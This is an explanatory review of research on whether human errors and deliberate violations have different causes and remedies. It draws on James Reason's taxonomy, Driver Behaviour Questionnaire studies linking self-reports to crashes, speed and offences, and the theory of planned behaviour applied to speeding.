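# Evidence that human errors and violations have different causes and remedies

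## What separates an error from a violation

In the study of accidents, an error is an unintended failure, and a violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or an accepted safe practice. For example, a speed camera might record two drivers doing 45 miles an hour in a 30 zone, but the driver who missed the sign has made an error, while the one who saw it and carried on at 45 has committed a violation.

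The European Commission's road safety website lists both deliberate and unintentional reasons for speeding. Drivers who speed on purpose say they were keeping up with the traffic, were in a hurry, were bored, or like driving fast. Other drivers do not know the limit, either because there was no sign or because they missed it. In the United States, speeding is the risky behaviour that drivers most often report, according to the AAA Foundation's *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, and the federal road safety agency estimates that almost 30% of motor vehicle deaths in 2023 were related to it.

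Safety researchers claim that violations depend on attitudes, social norms and incentives, and fall when those change, while errors depend on skill, attention and information, and fall with training, better design and better data. For example, a bigger road sign might help a driver who missed the original, but it seems useless for one who read the sign and ignored it. If the claim is true of people in general, it should hold for pilots and nurses as well as drivers, and perhaps for the managers of an AI company who decide whether a new model is safe to release.

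### The kinds of error and violation

Most of the vocabulary comes from the British psychologist James Reason. He defined an error as any occasion when a planned series of actions or thoughts misses its goal for reasons other than chance. In Reason's example, a pedestrian knocked down by falling space debris has not made an error, and a golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree onto the green has not played a correct shot.

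Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* classifies errors by where the failure happened. Slips and lapses occur when the plan is sound but the action goes wrong. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 has made a slip. A nurse who forgets a dose until after it was due has had a lapse, a failure of memory or attention. A mistake occurs when the action goes exactly as planned but the plan is wrong, as when a physician adjusts an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease using the wrong formula, believing it to be the right one.

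Violations differ in what prompts them. Routine violations are habits that the people in charge tolerate. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, gives the example of staff who regularly dispense medicine from prescriptions that local doctors have not signed. Working conditions provoke situational violations. Reason's chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* describes a British Rail rule that forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Sometimes the coupling was too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact, so a shunter who obeyed the rule could not join the wagons. Every year, some who broke it died between the buffers. Reason adds that a shortcut first taken out of necessity often turns out to be easier and becomes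 a habit.

Exceptional violations are rare responses to unusual circumstances. Reason considers the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986 the best-documented case, in which the operators shut down one safety system after another to finish a test. He calls violations optimising when people break rules for excitement or to show off their skill. Of the 31 violations the researchers identified in the pharmacies, 14 were routine, eight situational, five exceptional and four optimising.

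Violations differ from errors in intention, because the person knows they are departing from a rule and goes ahead anyway. Nearly all errors and violations involve some intention. The physician with the wrong formula meant to use that formula, and the shunter meant to stand between the wagons. Neither wanted anyone to get hurt, but only the shunter knew the act broke a rule. Reason puts people who want the damage, such as saboteurs and terrorists, in a separate category.

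In *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, Hobbs (2008) suggests telling errors from violations by imagining what the person would have said on realising that they had not acted correctly. After a lapse they would say "I forgot", after a slip "I didn't mean to do that", and after one common sort of mistake "I assumed". After a violation they would say "Nobody follows that procedure", or promise that it would be fine just this once. Hobbs concedes that an investigator can never know for certain what someone was thinking. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that people often take a mistake for a violation when the real problem is that nobody taught the worker the safe procedure.

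### How violations entered the field

Reason came to the subject through slips. In the early 1970s he was making tea while a hungry cat howled at him, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. Darby (2014) retells the story in *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's memoir, and gives Reason's explanation. Making tea and feeding the cat were both habits that needed little thought. The cat caught his attention just as he was about to spoon in the tea, and he performed a movement from one habit in the middle of the other. Attention and habit are enough to explain the slip, without knowing what Reason valued, what his colleagues would have thought of him, or whether any rules applied. Researchers at that time mostly studied error in this way, as a fault in how an individual takes in, stores and uses information.

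At Chernobyl, the operators made a slip early on, when they let the reactor's power fall below the level the test required. They then knowingly continued outside the operating procedures, partly because they did not understand the reactor's physics and partly because they were determined to complete the test, which was of a generator meant to keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. Theories of attention and memory could not explain that determination, so Reason concluded that the field also had to study motives, social pressures, institutions and, above all, the rules themselves.

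Other disasters of the 1980s led Reason to the same view. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) grouped the errors and violations of front-line staff together as "active failures" and argued that the decisions of managers and designers were the greater danger. He cited an American analysis of 387 root causes of incidents at nuclear plants. Human performance problems made up 52% of the causes. Within that group, deficient procedures or documents accounted for 43% and failures to follow procedures for 16%. The last category does not separate operators who forgot a procedure from those who ignored it. Classification can also be inconsistent, as Reason called the ferry's open doors an oversight in 1990 but counted them among violations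 in his later chapter.

Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) tested the distinction statistically in *Errors and violations on the roads*. They used the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ) to ask 520 drivers how often they committed various errors and violations, and found that the answers about errors and the answers about violations formed separate groups.

### Two claims, not one

Reason and colleagues introduced errors and violations as forms of behaviour that may have "different psychological origins and demand different modes of remediation". A survey of what drivers do can provide evidence only about the origins, not the remedies, yet the two claims tend to be presented together. *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (de Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015) summarises the 1990 argument as saying that the psychological pathways differ and "therefore" the remedies must too.

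Errors and violations do not necessarily require different remedies just because they have different causes. A device that held every car to the speed limit would stop both the driver who missed the sign and the driver who ignored it from speeding. Some causes may also be impossible to act on. James Reason observes that young men are the most likely to break rules, and that society has no acceptable way to change their testosterone levels.

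The remedies could differ even where the causes overlap. According to Hobbs, time pressure is particularly likely to lead aircraft engineers both to forget steps and to skip them on purpose. A reminder at the end of the job might catch a forgotten step but do nothing about one skipped on purpose. So establishing whether errors and violations have different causes would not settle whether they need different remedies.

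### What would prove the causal claim

To show that errors and violations have different causes, researchers need at least one factor that predicts violations but not errors, and another that predicts errors but not violations. If they found only that thrill-seeking predicts violations but not errors, errors might have other causes, or drivers might remember their errors so badly that their answers are mostly noise, which no factor would predict. Finding a factor that predicts errors but not violations rules out the second explanation.

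Researchers usually measure prediction with the correlation, r, a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 0 they have no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation between people on one measure that is associated with variation on the other. A correlation of 0.3, which is respectable in this field, accounts for about 9% of that variation.

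De Winter and colleagues report two results that fit the idea that errors and violations have different causes. Schwebel and colleagues (2007) found that people's sensation-seeking scores correlated with their violations on the DBQ (r = 0.29) but not with their errors (r = -0.07). Scialfa and colleagues (2013) found that scores on tests of hazard perception, the ability to spot danger developing on the road, correlated more strongly with errors (about 0.35) than with violations (about 0.10). These results illustrate the idea more than they prove it. They come from separate groups of people, and Schwebel's group had only 101 members, so chance could shift a correlation by up to about 0.2 in either direction. A factor could also predict a behaviour without causing it. For example, being young might lead drivers both to seek more thrills and to break more rules.

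Much of this evidence rests on self-report surveys, in which people say how often they do certain things. Surveys are cheap and can record whether a driver meant to do something, which a camera can't, but they depend on memory and honesty. When women in the 1990 survey reported more harmless lapses than men, Reason and colleagues acknowledged that the women might just have been more honest. Surveys are also prone to common method bias, a false or inflated correlation that arises because both measures come from the same person answering the same survey. For example, people who like to look good may underreport both their violations and their crashes, which would make the two seem related even if they aren't.

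Observation avoids that problem. An observer in the cockpit or on the ward writes down what people do, or an instrument records a car's speed. But observation doesn't reveal intention, which is what separates an error from a violation. A skipped check looks the same whether the engineer forgot it or decided against it, so observers have to infer which it was. Surveys and observation have different weaknesses, so a result found in both is stronger evidence than one found only in surveys.

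### What would prove the remedy claim

The test for remedies is more demanding. Researchers must try both remedies on both behaviours and compare all four results, and each remedy must work better on its own target. If a campaign to change attitudes cuts deliberate speeding by a tenth, the campaign has worked, but researchers still don't know whether it would have cut errors by as much, or whether a training course would have cut speeding by more.

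The best way to test each remedy is a randomised trial. Researchers decide by chance who receives the remedy, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the remedy caused the difference. When drivers choose for themselves whether to take a safety course, those who sign up may already have been more careful than those who don't.

Reason's chapter on violations describes a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform, in which four factors predicted 64% of the variance in violating, meaning the differences between operators in how much they broke rules. The factors were the operator's expectation of violating, the opportunity to do the job another way, a feeling of competence, and the quality of the planning. Supervision and punishment predicted only 20%, and adding them to the four factors raised the total to just 67%. Reason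 concluded that work on the four factors could greatly reduce violations, while a focus on detection and punishment would bring only marginal gains. He may be right, but the figures he gives are for prediction and do not show whether violations fall when a company improves its planning. The first factor is also the operator's own estimate of how likely he is to violate, which is close to measuring the same thing twice. And the figures cover only violations, so they cannot show that errors would respond differently.

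It is also hard to decide which remedy belongs to which behaviour. HSE advises that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, since they happen to skilled people doing familiar work, and recommends better design for them. It recommends training for mistakes. Its remedies for violations include practical rules, explanations of why a rule exists, involving the workforce in drawing rules up, better detection, and "designing violations out". Design is therefore a remedy for both classes, while training suits only some errors. Reason blames bad procedures for half or more of the problem of non-compliance, and rewriting a procedure is closer to giving people better information than to changing their attitudes. A fair trial therefore has to match the remedy to the kind of error or violation as well as to the class. If a course left drivers making as many slips as before, that would be consistent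 with HSE's advice and only weak evidence against the claim that errors and violations need different remedies.

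## What the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire shows

The 1990 version of the DBQ had 50 items. Drivers usually rate each one on a six-point scale from "never" to "nearly all the time". *Measuring errors and violations on the road* (Rowe, Roman and colleagues, 2014) uses a shorter version and lists its items in abbreviated form. One violation is "Disregard speed limit on residential road", and one error is "Missed give way signs and avoided colliding with traffic". A more harmless item is forgetting where you left the car in a car park.

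### How factor analysis sorts the answers

Reason and colleagues used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to find out whether their 520 drivers' answers fell into groups. Both methods start from the correlations between every pair of items, of which the questionnaire had 50. Suppose that drivers who admit to speeding on residential roads also tend to admit to racing away from traffic lights, but that neither answer helps much in predicting whether they lose their car in car parks. The analyst can then replace the first two answers with a single underlying score, called a factor. An item's loading on a factor is roughly its correlation with that factor, and items with high loadings on the same factor form a group. The analyst decides how many of these groups to keep and what to call them.

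Reason and colleagues kept three factors, which they called violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. DBQ researchers therefore use "error" more narrowly than usual, to mean misjudgements and failures of observation that could hurt someone, and call absent-minded slips "lapses". Many later papers combine errors and lapses into one errors score.

A factor shows which answers are correlated, but not why. Speeding and racing from the lights might be correlated because both appeal to people who enjoy risk, because both are easier in a powerful car, or because some drivers are more willing than others to admit to them. So the 1990 result was consistent with errors and violations having separate causes, but could not establish that they do.

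The number of groups also depends partly on researchers' choices. The DBQ has no official scoring system, and researchers have reported two, three and four factors. When de Winter and colleagues analysed a large British data set, one standard test gave three factors and a variant gave between eight and 11. They kept two, partly on theoretical grounds, because errors and violations almost always appear as the two broadest groups whichever version of the DBQ researchers use. Blockey and Hartley (1995) also found three factors in an early Australian replication with 135 drivers, *Aberrant driving behaviour*, but two were kinds of error (general and dangerous) and the third was dangerous violations.

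### Age and sex

In the 1990 survey, violations declined with age but errors did not, and men of all ages reported more violations than women. Later surveys found a similar decline in violations with age. *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement* (Parker, Reason and colleagues, 1995) reports a correlation of -0.44 between age and violations among over 1,600 drivers, and the correlation was -0.46 in a later survey of 3,908 drivers. Correlations of that size account for about a fifth of the variation in violations, which is a lot for this field.

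Police records support the pattern. De Winter and colleagues plot Californian figures in which speeding offences fall steadily with age, while offences at signs and signals, adjusted for distance driven, stay about level after 30. They suggest that older drivers often run signs by accident because their eyesight and ability to divide attention have declined. If so, the police are recording errors as violations, and those errors don't fall with age.

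Accident investigations and police records also support the sex difference, so differences in how honestly men and women answer questionnaires can't fully explain it. Men get more speeding tickets. In a 1977 British study of drivers at fault in accidents, Storie judged that 25% of the men had been driving too fast for the conditions, compared with 12% of the women, while errors of skill were nearly twice as common among the women.

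The evidence on errors and age is less consistent. Blockey and Hartley found that young drivers reported more dangerous errors as well as more violations, but their sample of 135 people was small compared with those of the other studies. Researchers also disagree about whether the scores mean the same thing for everyone. Mattsson concluded in 2012 that a Finnish version of the DBQ measured different factors in men and women and in different age groups, which would make comparisons between these groups unreliable. De Winter later analysed a British version and found almost identical factor loadings for men and women.

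Violations fall with age and are more common among men, while errors mostly don't fall with age and are slightly more common among women. Age and sex are only proxies for the actual causes, but these differences would be hard to explain if errors and violations shared all their causes.

### Errors and violations rise together

Drivers who report more violations also tend to report more errors. Rowe and colleagues say the correlation ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across studies. They call a relationship of that size unexpected because errors and violations are supposed to come from separate psychological processes.

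Rowe and colleagues compared 11 statistical models of DBQ answers from Cohort II, a British government study that followed people who had just passed their driving test. The 12,012 drivers in the analysis completed the questionnaire up to four times over three years. The best model was a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor that affects every item, a specific factor that affects only one group of items, and a remainder unique to that item. The specific factors were ordinary violations, aggressive violations (such as chasing a driver who has annoyed you), slips and errors.

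On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is adequate, a model with a single factor scored 0.76 in the first survey and a model with only error and violation factors scored 0.83. The bifactor model scored 0.94. It had more adjustable parameters than the other models, which makes a good fit easier, but it also did better on an index that penalises extra parameters.

The square of an item's loading on a factor is the share of the variation in answers to that item that the factor explains. For speeding on a motorway, the general factor explained about 15% of the variation and the ordinary violations factor about 31%. For nearly hitting the car in front while queuing to turn left, which is an error, the general factor explained about 30% and the errors factor less than 1%. Only three of the eight error items had reliable loadings on the errors factor in all four surveys. So after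 the model has removed what all the items share, the ordinary violations still form a clear group, but the errors barely do.

A recent Spanish study shows the same overlap in a milder form. In *Updating the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ)*, Sánchez-López, Fernández-Berrocal and colleagues (2026) tested 2,292 drivers aged 18 to 79 on a version with two new items about using a phone at the wheel, which they classed as ordinary violations. A model with four factors (errors, lapses, ordinary violations and aggressive violations) fitted best, scoring 0.98 on the same index as before, but a model with a single factor for all 30 items scored 0.96.

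The case for separate causes depends a good deal on what the general factor measures. Rowe and colleagues consider three possibilities. Some people may drive more, and so have more chances to do every behaviour on the questionnaire. Some may have a trait that contributes to both errors and violations. In hyperactivity, for example, inattention might produce errors while impulsiveness produces violations. Some may simply tick higher numbers on any questionnaire, a form of common method bias.

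Mileage looks like the weakest of the three explanations for why errors and violations rise together. In de Winter and colleagues' analysis of Cohort II, drivers who drove more miles reported more violations (r = 0.16) but no more errors (r = -0.01), and a factor unrelated to errors can't explain the link.

Rowe and colleagues argue that the general factor can't be only a reporting habit, because it predicted crashes. They allowed for age, sex, mileage and the other factors, and found that each standard deviation on the general factor multiplied the odds of having had a crash by 1.21, compared with 1.15 for ordinary violations. A higher score on the specific errors factor went with slightly lower odds (0.91), perhaps because cautious people notice and remember more of their errors. But the drivers reported their own crashes in the same survey, so a reporting habit could also explain the link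 between the general factor and crashes.

A better test uses records of driving instead of the questionnaire. *Violations and errors during simulation-based driver training* (De Winter, Wieringa and colleagues, 2007) analysed simulator records from learners at Dutch driving schools, 520 of whom had completed a 15-lesson course in the standard order. The software logged 52 kinds of failure, and factor analysis again produced two main groups. One included speeding, driving less than a second behind the car in front and moving the clutch too fast. The other included drifting out of the lane, stalling and choosing the wrong gear. Men scored higher on the first group and women on the second, by about 0.8 standard deviations in each case.

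In the simulator, the error and violation scores had a correlation of only -0.10, whereas surveys usually find a positive correlation. Every learner drove for the same amount of time and nobody rated their own behaviour, so a good part of the overlap in surveys probably comes from how people fill in forms. This isn't proof, since the learners were mostly about 19, faced no real danger, and may have differed from one another less than drivers in general do. The software also could not detect intention, so De Winter and colleagues identified the groups as violations and errors partly by their resemblance to groups from earlier questionnaires. This was difficult for some failures, such as approaching a red light too fast, which was grouped with the errors, probably because the simulated lights were hard to see and often disappeared behind the projected mirror.

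The simulator results therefore fit the strict claim that errors and violations share no causes much better than the survey results do. Both sets of results fit the looser claim that errors and violations share some causes but each also has its own.

### Do the answers predict accidents?

Parker and colleagues reported in 1995 that drivers who committed more violations were more likely to have accidents, and that errors and lapses made no difference to accident risk. Researchers treated this finding as settled for several years. It fit the theory and implied that road safety campaigns should concentrate on deliberate behaviour.

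Larger datasets have weakened the evidence that violations and errors differ in how well they predict accidents. The first DBQ meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies in 2010, found correlations with self-reported accidents of 0.13 for violations and 0.10 for errors. De Winter and colleagues updated it in 2015, with 57,480 drivers for violations and 66,028 for errors. They also gathered the much smaller number of studies that used official or company accident records, and those that measured driving speed.

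| Correlation with | Violations | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported accidents | 0.13 (67 samples) | 0.09 (56 samples) |
| Recorded accidents | 0.04 (7 samples) | -0.03 (4 samples) |
| Recorded speed | 0.24 (20 samples) | -0.08 (16 samples) |

Errors predict self-reported accidents nearly as well as violations do when each is tested alone, but the gap widens when both scores go into one analysis. In Cohort II, with age, sex and mileage held constant, errors lost most of their predictive power while violations kept most of theirs, because violations also accounted for much of the variation in accidents that errors predicted on their own.

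The DBQ's correlations with accidents are all tiny. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in self-reported accidents, and the correlations with recorded accidents are indistinguishable from zero. The DBQ may have little to do with accidents, or accidents may be very hard to predict from anything.

### Why the correlations have to be small

A driver's accident liability is the number of accidents that driver would average over many repeats of the same three years. Even if researchers knew it exactly for every driver, it would correlate only moderately with the number of accidents drivers had in any single three-year period, because by chance most of the dangerous drivers would have none and a few careful drivers would have at least one.

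De Winter and colleagues simulated five million drivers to see how high the correlation could go. The answer matched a simple formula, a version of one that statisticians worked out in the first half of the 20th century:

r_max = √(m / (m + 1))

Here m is the mean number of accidents per driver in the period. The formula follows from adding two sources of variance. Drivers differ in liability, with variance V, and luck adds further variance, which for rare and independent events equals m. Liability therefore accounts for V / (V + m) of the variance in accident counts, and the square root of that share is the correlation. De Winter and colleagues assumed that liability follows an exponential distribution, in which most drivers have a low liability and a few have a high one. The variance of an exponential distribution is the square of its mean, so V is m² and the fraction simplifies to m /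 (m + 1).

Official records typically show about 0.16 accidents per driver over three years, so even a perfect measure of liability would correlate at only 0.37 with them (the square root of 0.16/1.16). Drivers' own reports typically give about 0.5 accidents over three years, since they include bumps that nobody told the police about. A perfect measure would correlate at only 0.58 with these self-reports (the square root of 0.5/1.5).

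Those ceilings depend on the exponential assumption, which nobody has verified. If liability were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the ceiling at 0.5 accidents per driver would be 0.38. If drivers hardly differed, it could be as low as 0.14. De Winter and colleagues think the true ceilings are probably lower than those their formula gives, because a driver's liability changes over time and because some of the worst drivers have died or stopped driving.

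The formula makes a correlation of 0.13 look stronger, since it is more than a fifth of the possible maximum. It also explains some of the drop in correlation from self-reported to recorded accidents. If recorded accidents differed only in being rarer, the correlation should fall from 0.13 to about 0.08. The observed average was 0.04, but the seven samples contained fewer than 1,800 people in total, and chance could shift their average by about 0.06 in either direction. The data are therefore compatible with both 0.08 and zero.

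The correlation between violations and recorded accidents varied widely across samples, from -0.18 among 101 drivers with an average age of 80 to 0.22 among drivers of three-wheeled vehicles. For the three-wheeler study, researchers deliberately recruited a group with a recent police-recorded crash and a comparison group, so crashes were much more common than in a normal sample. In a study of 651 motorcyclists, only 24 had a recorded crash.

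### The argument that the true effect is near zero

The Swedish researcher Anders af Wåhlberg and various colleagues have long argued that the correlation between the DBQ and accidents comes almost entirely from common method bias. Besides wanting to look good, drivers may tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. A recent crash may also remind a driver of other bad moments, so that they remember more errors and violations than an equally careless driver who hasn't crashed.

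Af Wåhlberg, Dorn and Kline (2011), in *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as a predictor of road traffic accidents*, compared self-reported and recorded accidents in four samples of private and professional drivers. The DBQ predicted only the self-reported accidents. The ceiling formula does not explain the lower correlations with recorded accidents. Across these samples, drivers had more recorded accidents on average than self-reported ones, so the ceiling for recorded accidents should have been higher.

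*The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor* (af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman, 2015) reanalysed the whole literature and added many unpublished results. Studies with self-reported accidents gave much larger effects than studies with recorded ones. Correlations shrank when researchers allowed for how much people drove. Published effects tended to be larger than unpublished ones, but not significantly so in statistical terms. The reanalysis concluded that the true correlation between violations and accidents is probably below 0.07, and very close to zero.

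The two camps shared data. De Winter gave af Wåhlberg the raw figures from the 2010 meta-analysis, and de Winter and colleagues' update included 11 correlations that af Wåhlberg's group had obtained by writing to authors. De Winter and colleagues found no significant sign that journals favoured positive results and no decline in the effect size over the years. The largest surveys, with more than 8,000 drivers, gave much the same correlations as the rest. They also pointed out that violations still predicted accidents in Cohort II with mileage held constant.

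Besides the ceiling on the correlation, their main reply was to combine several years of data. If the rarity of accidents keeps the correlation down, counting them over a longer period should raise it. Among the 975 Cohort II drivers who answered every question in all four surveys, violations correlated with accidents at 0.14 on average within single surveys, and errors at 0.11. Combining the four surveys raised these figures to 0.24 and 0.19. In a second data set, with 382 drivers and five surveys, the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.19 for violations but only from 0.03 to 0.04 for errors.

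The ceiling argument predicts this rise, but so does common method bias if the bias is a stable habit. A driver who underreports violations and accidents in every survey will have low totals for both, and adding up the surveys makes that habit show more clearly.

One DBQ item inflates the correlation between errors and accidents because it describes an accident. Drivers rate how often they "Hit something when reversing that you had not previously seen". This item had a correlation of 0.31 with accidents over the four surveys, the highest of any item. But removing it lowered the errors scale's correlation with accidents only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.18.

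The best evidence on the dispute came later from SHRP2, an American project in which researchers fitted instruments to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers and recorded their everyday driving for a little over a year on average. *The relationship between the Driver Behavior Questionnaire, Sensation Seeking Scale, and recorded crashes* (De Winter, Dreger and colleagues, 2018) compared the DBQ answers of 2,737 of these drivers with the crashes they reported from the previous three years and the crashes the instruments recorded. Violations correlated at 0.13 with self-reported crashes, the same figure as in the meta-analysis, but at 0.06 with recorded crashes. Slips and lapses correlated at about 0.10 with self-reported crashes and about 0.05 with recorded ones.

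The drop can't be due to crashes being rare, because the instruments recorded about 0.6 crashes per driver, while the drivers had reported about 0.3. By the ceiling formula, violations should have had a correlation of roughly 0.16 with the recorded crashes. Common method bias is the obvious possible explanation. The two counts may also have covered different events, since only about a sixth of the recorded crashes were serious enough to report to the police, and a driver who clips something at walking pace may not think of it as a crash. Violations might predict serious crashes better than minor ones. Their correlation with the most serious crashes in SHRP2, those with an airbag deployment, an injury or a rollover, was just 0.02, but only 3% of drivers had such a crash, which keeps the ceiling low.

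Af Wåhlberg's side is probably right that self-reports roughly double the correlation with crashes, but the correlation that remains could still be important. The maximum possible correlation with official records is about 0.37, so even 0.07 would be nearly a fifth of it. More awkwardly for the distinction between errors and violations, both have almost the same correlation with recorded crashes. After de Winter, Dreger and colleagues adjusted for distance driven, it was 0.04 for violations, 0.04 for slips and 0.05 for lapses.

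### Recorded speed and offences

Everyday driving is a better test than crashes of whether errors and violations differ, because both can cause crashes and chance plays a large part in whether one happens. In the 2015 meta-analysis, violations had a correlation of 0.24 with recorded speed, and errors had a very small negative correlation. Most of the evidence on violations comes from a study in which researchers measured the speeds of 5,047 drivers on the road without the drivers noticing. Because these speeds weren't self-reported, common method bias can't have created the correlation.

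SHRP2 gave similar results for other habits. Violations correlated at 0.21 with hard left turns per mile and at 0.24 with hard right turns per mile, while the correlations for slips and lapses were close to zero. Violations also correlated at 0.20 with near-crashes, compared with 0.04 for slips and 0.03 for lapses. De Winter and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established how well near-crashes serve as a proxy for crashes.

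Official records of offences are another check. Martinussen, Møller and colleagues (2017), in *How indicative is a self-reported driving behaviour profile of police-registered traffic law offences?*, drew 3,683 drivers at random from the Danish licence register and sorted them into four groups by their answers to the DBQ and a questionnaire about driving skill. They then looked the drivers up in national statistics. In the group they called "violating unsafe drivers", 22.4% had a registered traffic offence, 2.8 times the average of the other groups. Membership of this group still predicted offences after they allowed for social background and distance driven, although a non-traffic criminal record was a stronger predictor.

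The four groups did not differ in registered accidents, but only 1.1% of the drivers, or about 40 people, had one in six years. De Winter and colleagues estimate that six or seven of them were in the violating group. By the ceiling formula, even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.10 at that accident rate.

Convicted drivers also differ from other drivers on the violations scale but not on the errors scale. In a study that de Winter and colleagues cite, 50 people with a recent history of driving under the influence had a median violations score of 24.5, against 17 for 106 people without one, and the groups did not differ significantly on errors. Some registered offences must be errors, such as missing a sign, which should make the contrast between the scales harder to detect.

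Newer studies with other questionnaires add a little evidence. *Assessing Risky Driving Behaviours of Chinese Drivers Aged 55–65 Years* (Chen, Cheng and Sun, 2025) found that scores on a 13-item risky driving scale correlated at 0.16 with accidents in police records, which suggests that self-reports can predict recorded accidents after all. However, only 24 of the 279 drivers had a recorded accident, and the scale does not separate errors from violations. *Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator* (Baran, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a questionnaire and simulator performance identified drivers with more offences, but it included only 27 truckers and relied on their own reports of their offences.

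### The weakness of the errors scale

Violations scores track recorded speed and offences in a way that errors scores don't. DBQ researchers have much less evidence of outcomes that errors scores track and violations scores don't, and one reason may be that the questionnaire measures errors badly.

Unintentional error contributes to about half of road accidents, according to the investigations that de Winter and colleagues cite, so a good measure of errors should predict accidents at least moderately well. It should also show improvement as drivers become more skilled, but DBQ error scores stay roughly constant in the first few years after the driving test, when accident risk falls steeply as skill improves. Drivers may forget their errors, or they may judge themselves against friends who passed the test at about the same time and are improving just as fast. Drivers also fail to notice many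 of their errors, whereas someone who breaks a speed limit on purpose knows it at the time.

Several teams have compared drivers' DBQ answers with driving instructors' ratings of their driving on real roads, and most of the correlations were weak. However, the instructors' ratings are themselves unreliable, since the same driver can score quite differently on a second test. These comparisons have therefore not helped much in judging whether DBQ answers are accurate.

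In a Spanish study, Sánchez-López and colleagues had 134 drivers fill in the DBQ twice, four weeks apart. Test-retest reliability, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.83 for ordinary violations and 0.87 for aggressive violations, but 0.68 for lapses and only 0.58 for errors. An unreliable measure has lower correlations with everything, and the standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability. This raises the meta-analysis correlations with self-reported accidents from 0.13 to about 0.14 for violations and from 0.09 to about 0.12 for errors. The corrected figures are rough because the reliabilities come from one country and one version of the questionnaire. But they suggest that much of the apparent advantage of violations in predicting accidents could come from drivers reporting their violations more consistently than their errors.

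A questionnaire for cyclists has shown the same weakness. The version described in *Adaptation and Validity of the Chinese Version of the Bicycle Rider Behaviour Questionnaire* separates deliberate violations from unintentional failures, and its least reliable scale was the one for errors in controlling the bicycle.

De Winter and colleagues suggest replacing the questionnaire's vague answers, such as "quite often", with numbers. Rowe and colleagues doubt that any form of self-report can measure some of the relevant abilities, because a driver who is a few hundred milliseconds slow to spot a hazard has no way of knowing it. They suggest that driving simulators may measure such errors better.

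## The causes of violations and of errors among drivers

Young men report more violations than other drivers, but age and sex alone don't explain why they speed. To find the reasons, psychologists have mostly used the theory of planned behaviour, which Icek Ajzen proposed in 1985 to explain deliberate actions. Research on errors is more scattered, covering how quickly drivers spot danger, how well they control the car, and how their attention varies with age and illness.

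### The theory of planned behaviour

Suppose a driver alone on an empty road at night is wondering whether to do 40 miles an hour where the limit is 30. According to the theory of planned behavior, what she does depends mainly on her intention, which depends on her attitude, the subjective norm and her perceived control. Her attitude is how good or bad an idea she thinks it is to do 40 there. The subjective norm is whether she thinks the people who matter to her, such as her partner, would approve. Perceived control is how far she thinks the choice is hers, and here it probably is, since she has no traffic to keep up with.

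Perceived control also affects behaviour directly, because people don't always manage to do what they intend. The driver might mean to stay at 30 but drift up to 40 out of habit, although that would be an error rather than a violation.

Researchers can break an attitude down into the outcomes a driver expects. For each outcome they multiply how likely she thinks it is (b) by how good or bad she thinks it would be (e), and then add up the results:

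attitude = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …

If she thinks she is very likely to get home sooner (3) and would quite like that (+1), while a fine is unlikely (1) but would be awful (-3), her attitude comes to zero. If she then hears about a new speed camera and raises the likelihood of a fine to 2, it falls to -3. The subjective norm works in the same way, with each person's expected opinion multiplied by how much she wants to go along with it. The three scores then combine to predict intention:

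intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × subjective norm + w₃ × perceived control

Researchers estimate the weights (w) from survey data, so attitude might matter a great deal for speeding and much less for another violation.

Some questionnaires ask people how much they agree with a list of statements, without the multiplication. In *Measuring cognitive determinants of speeding*, Paris and Van den Broucke gave 116 Flemish civil servants statements such as "Driving fast makes you feel independent and free" to measure attitude and "My partner thinks that I should respect the speed limits" to measure norms.

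The first large test on drivers came from the Manchester group that had produced the DBQ. *Intention to commit driving violations* (Parker, Manstead and colleagues, 1992) surveyed 881 drivers about drink-driving, speeding, following too closely and risky overtaking. Attitude, subjective norm and perceived control together explained 47% of the variance in the intention to speed. For all four violations, subjective norms were more strongly related to intention than attitudes were. *Determinants of intention to commit driving violations* (Parker, Manstead and colleagues, 1992) used the same survey and identified beliefs about the violations that separated younger drivers from older, statistically safer ones.

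*Predicting risky driving behaviours using the theory of planned behaviour* (Somoray, White and colleagues, 2024) pooled 94 samples from studies of speeding, driving under the influence, distracted driving and seat belt use. The theory explained 30% to 51% of the variance in intention, depending on the behaviour. Attitude was the strongest predictor, which contradicts the 1992 result. The disagreement would matter to a campaign designer choosing whether to change what drivers think of speeding or what they believe their friends think of it. It matters less for the claim about causes, which includes both attitudes and norms.

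If attitudes, norms and perceived control cause violations, they should also explain why age and sex predict violations. *Applications of the theory of planned behaviour to drivers' speeding behaviour* (Elliott, Armitage and Baughan, 2004) tested this with almost 600 drivers, who answered questions based on the theory and reported three months later how well they had kept to speed limits. Age, sex, mileage and social class explained 17% of the variance in reported compliance. Adding the theory's variables explained another 32 percentage points and significantly reduced the effects of age and sex. So young men seem to speed partly because their intentions and sense of control differ from other drivers'.

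### Why predicting intention is not enough

Drivers usually report their attitudes and intentions on the same form, and people like their answers to be consistent. Someone who has just agreed that driving fast is exciting may feel that she ought to say she intends to do it. The two questions also overlap in meaning, since a person who thinks speeding is a good idea is already close to intending to speed. A strong correlation between attitudes and intentions may therefore be little evidence of how people drive.

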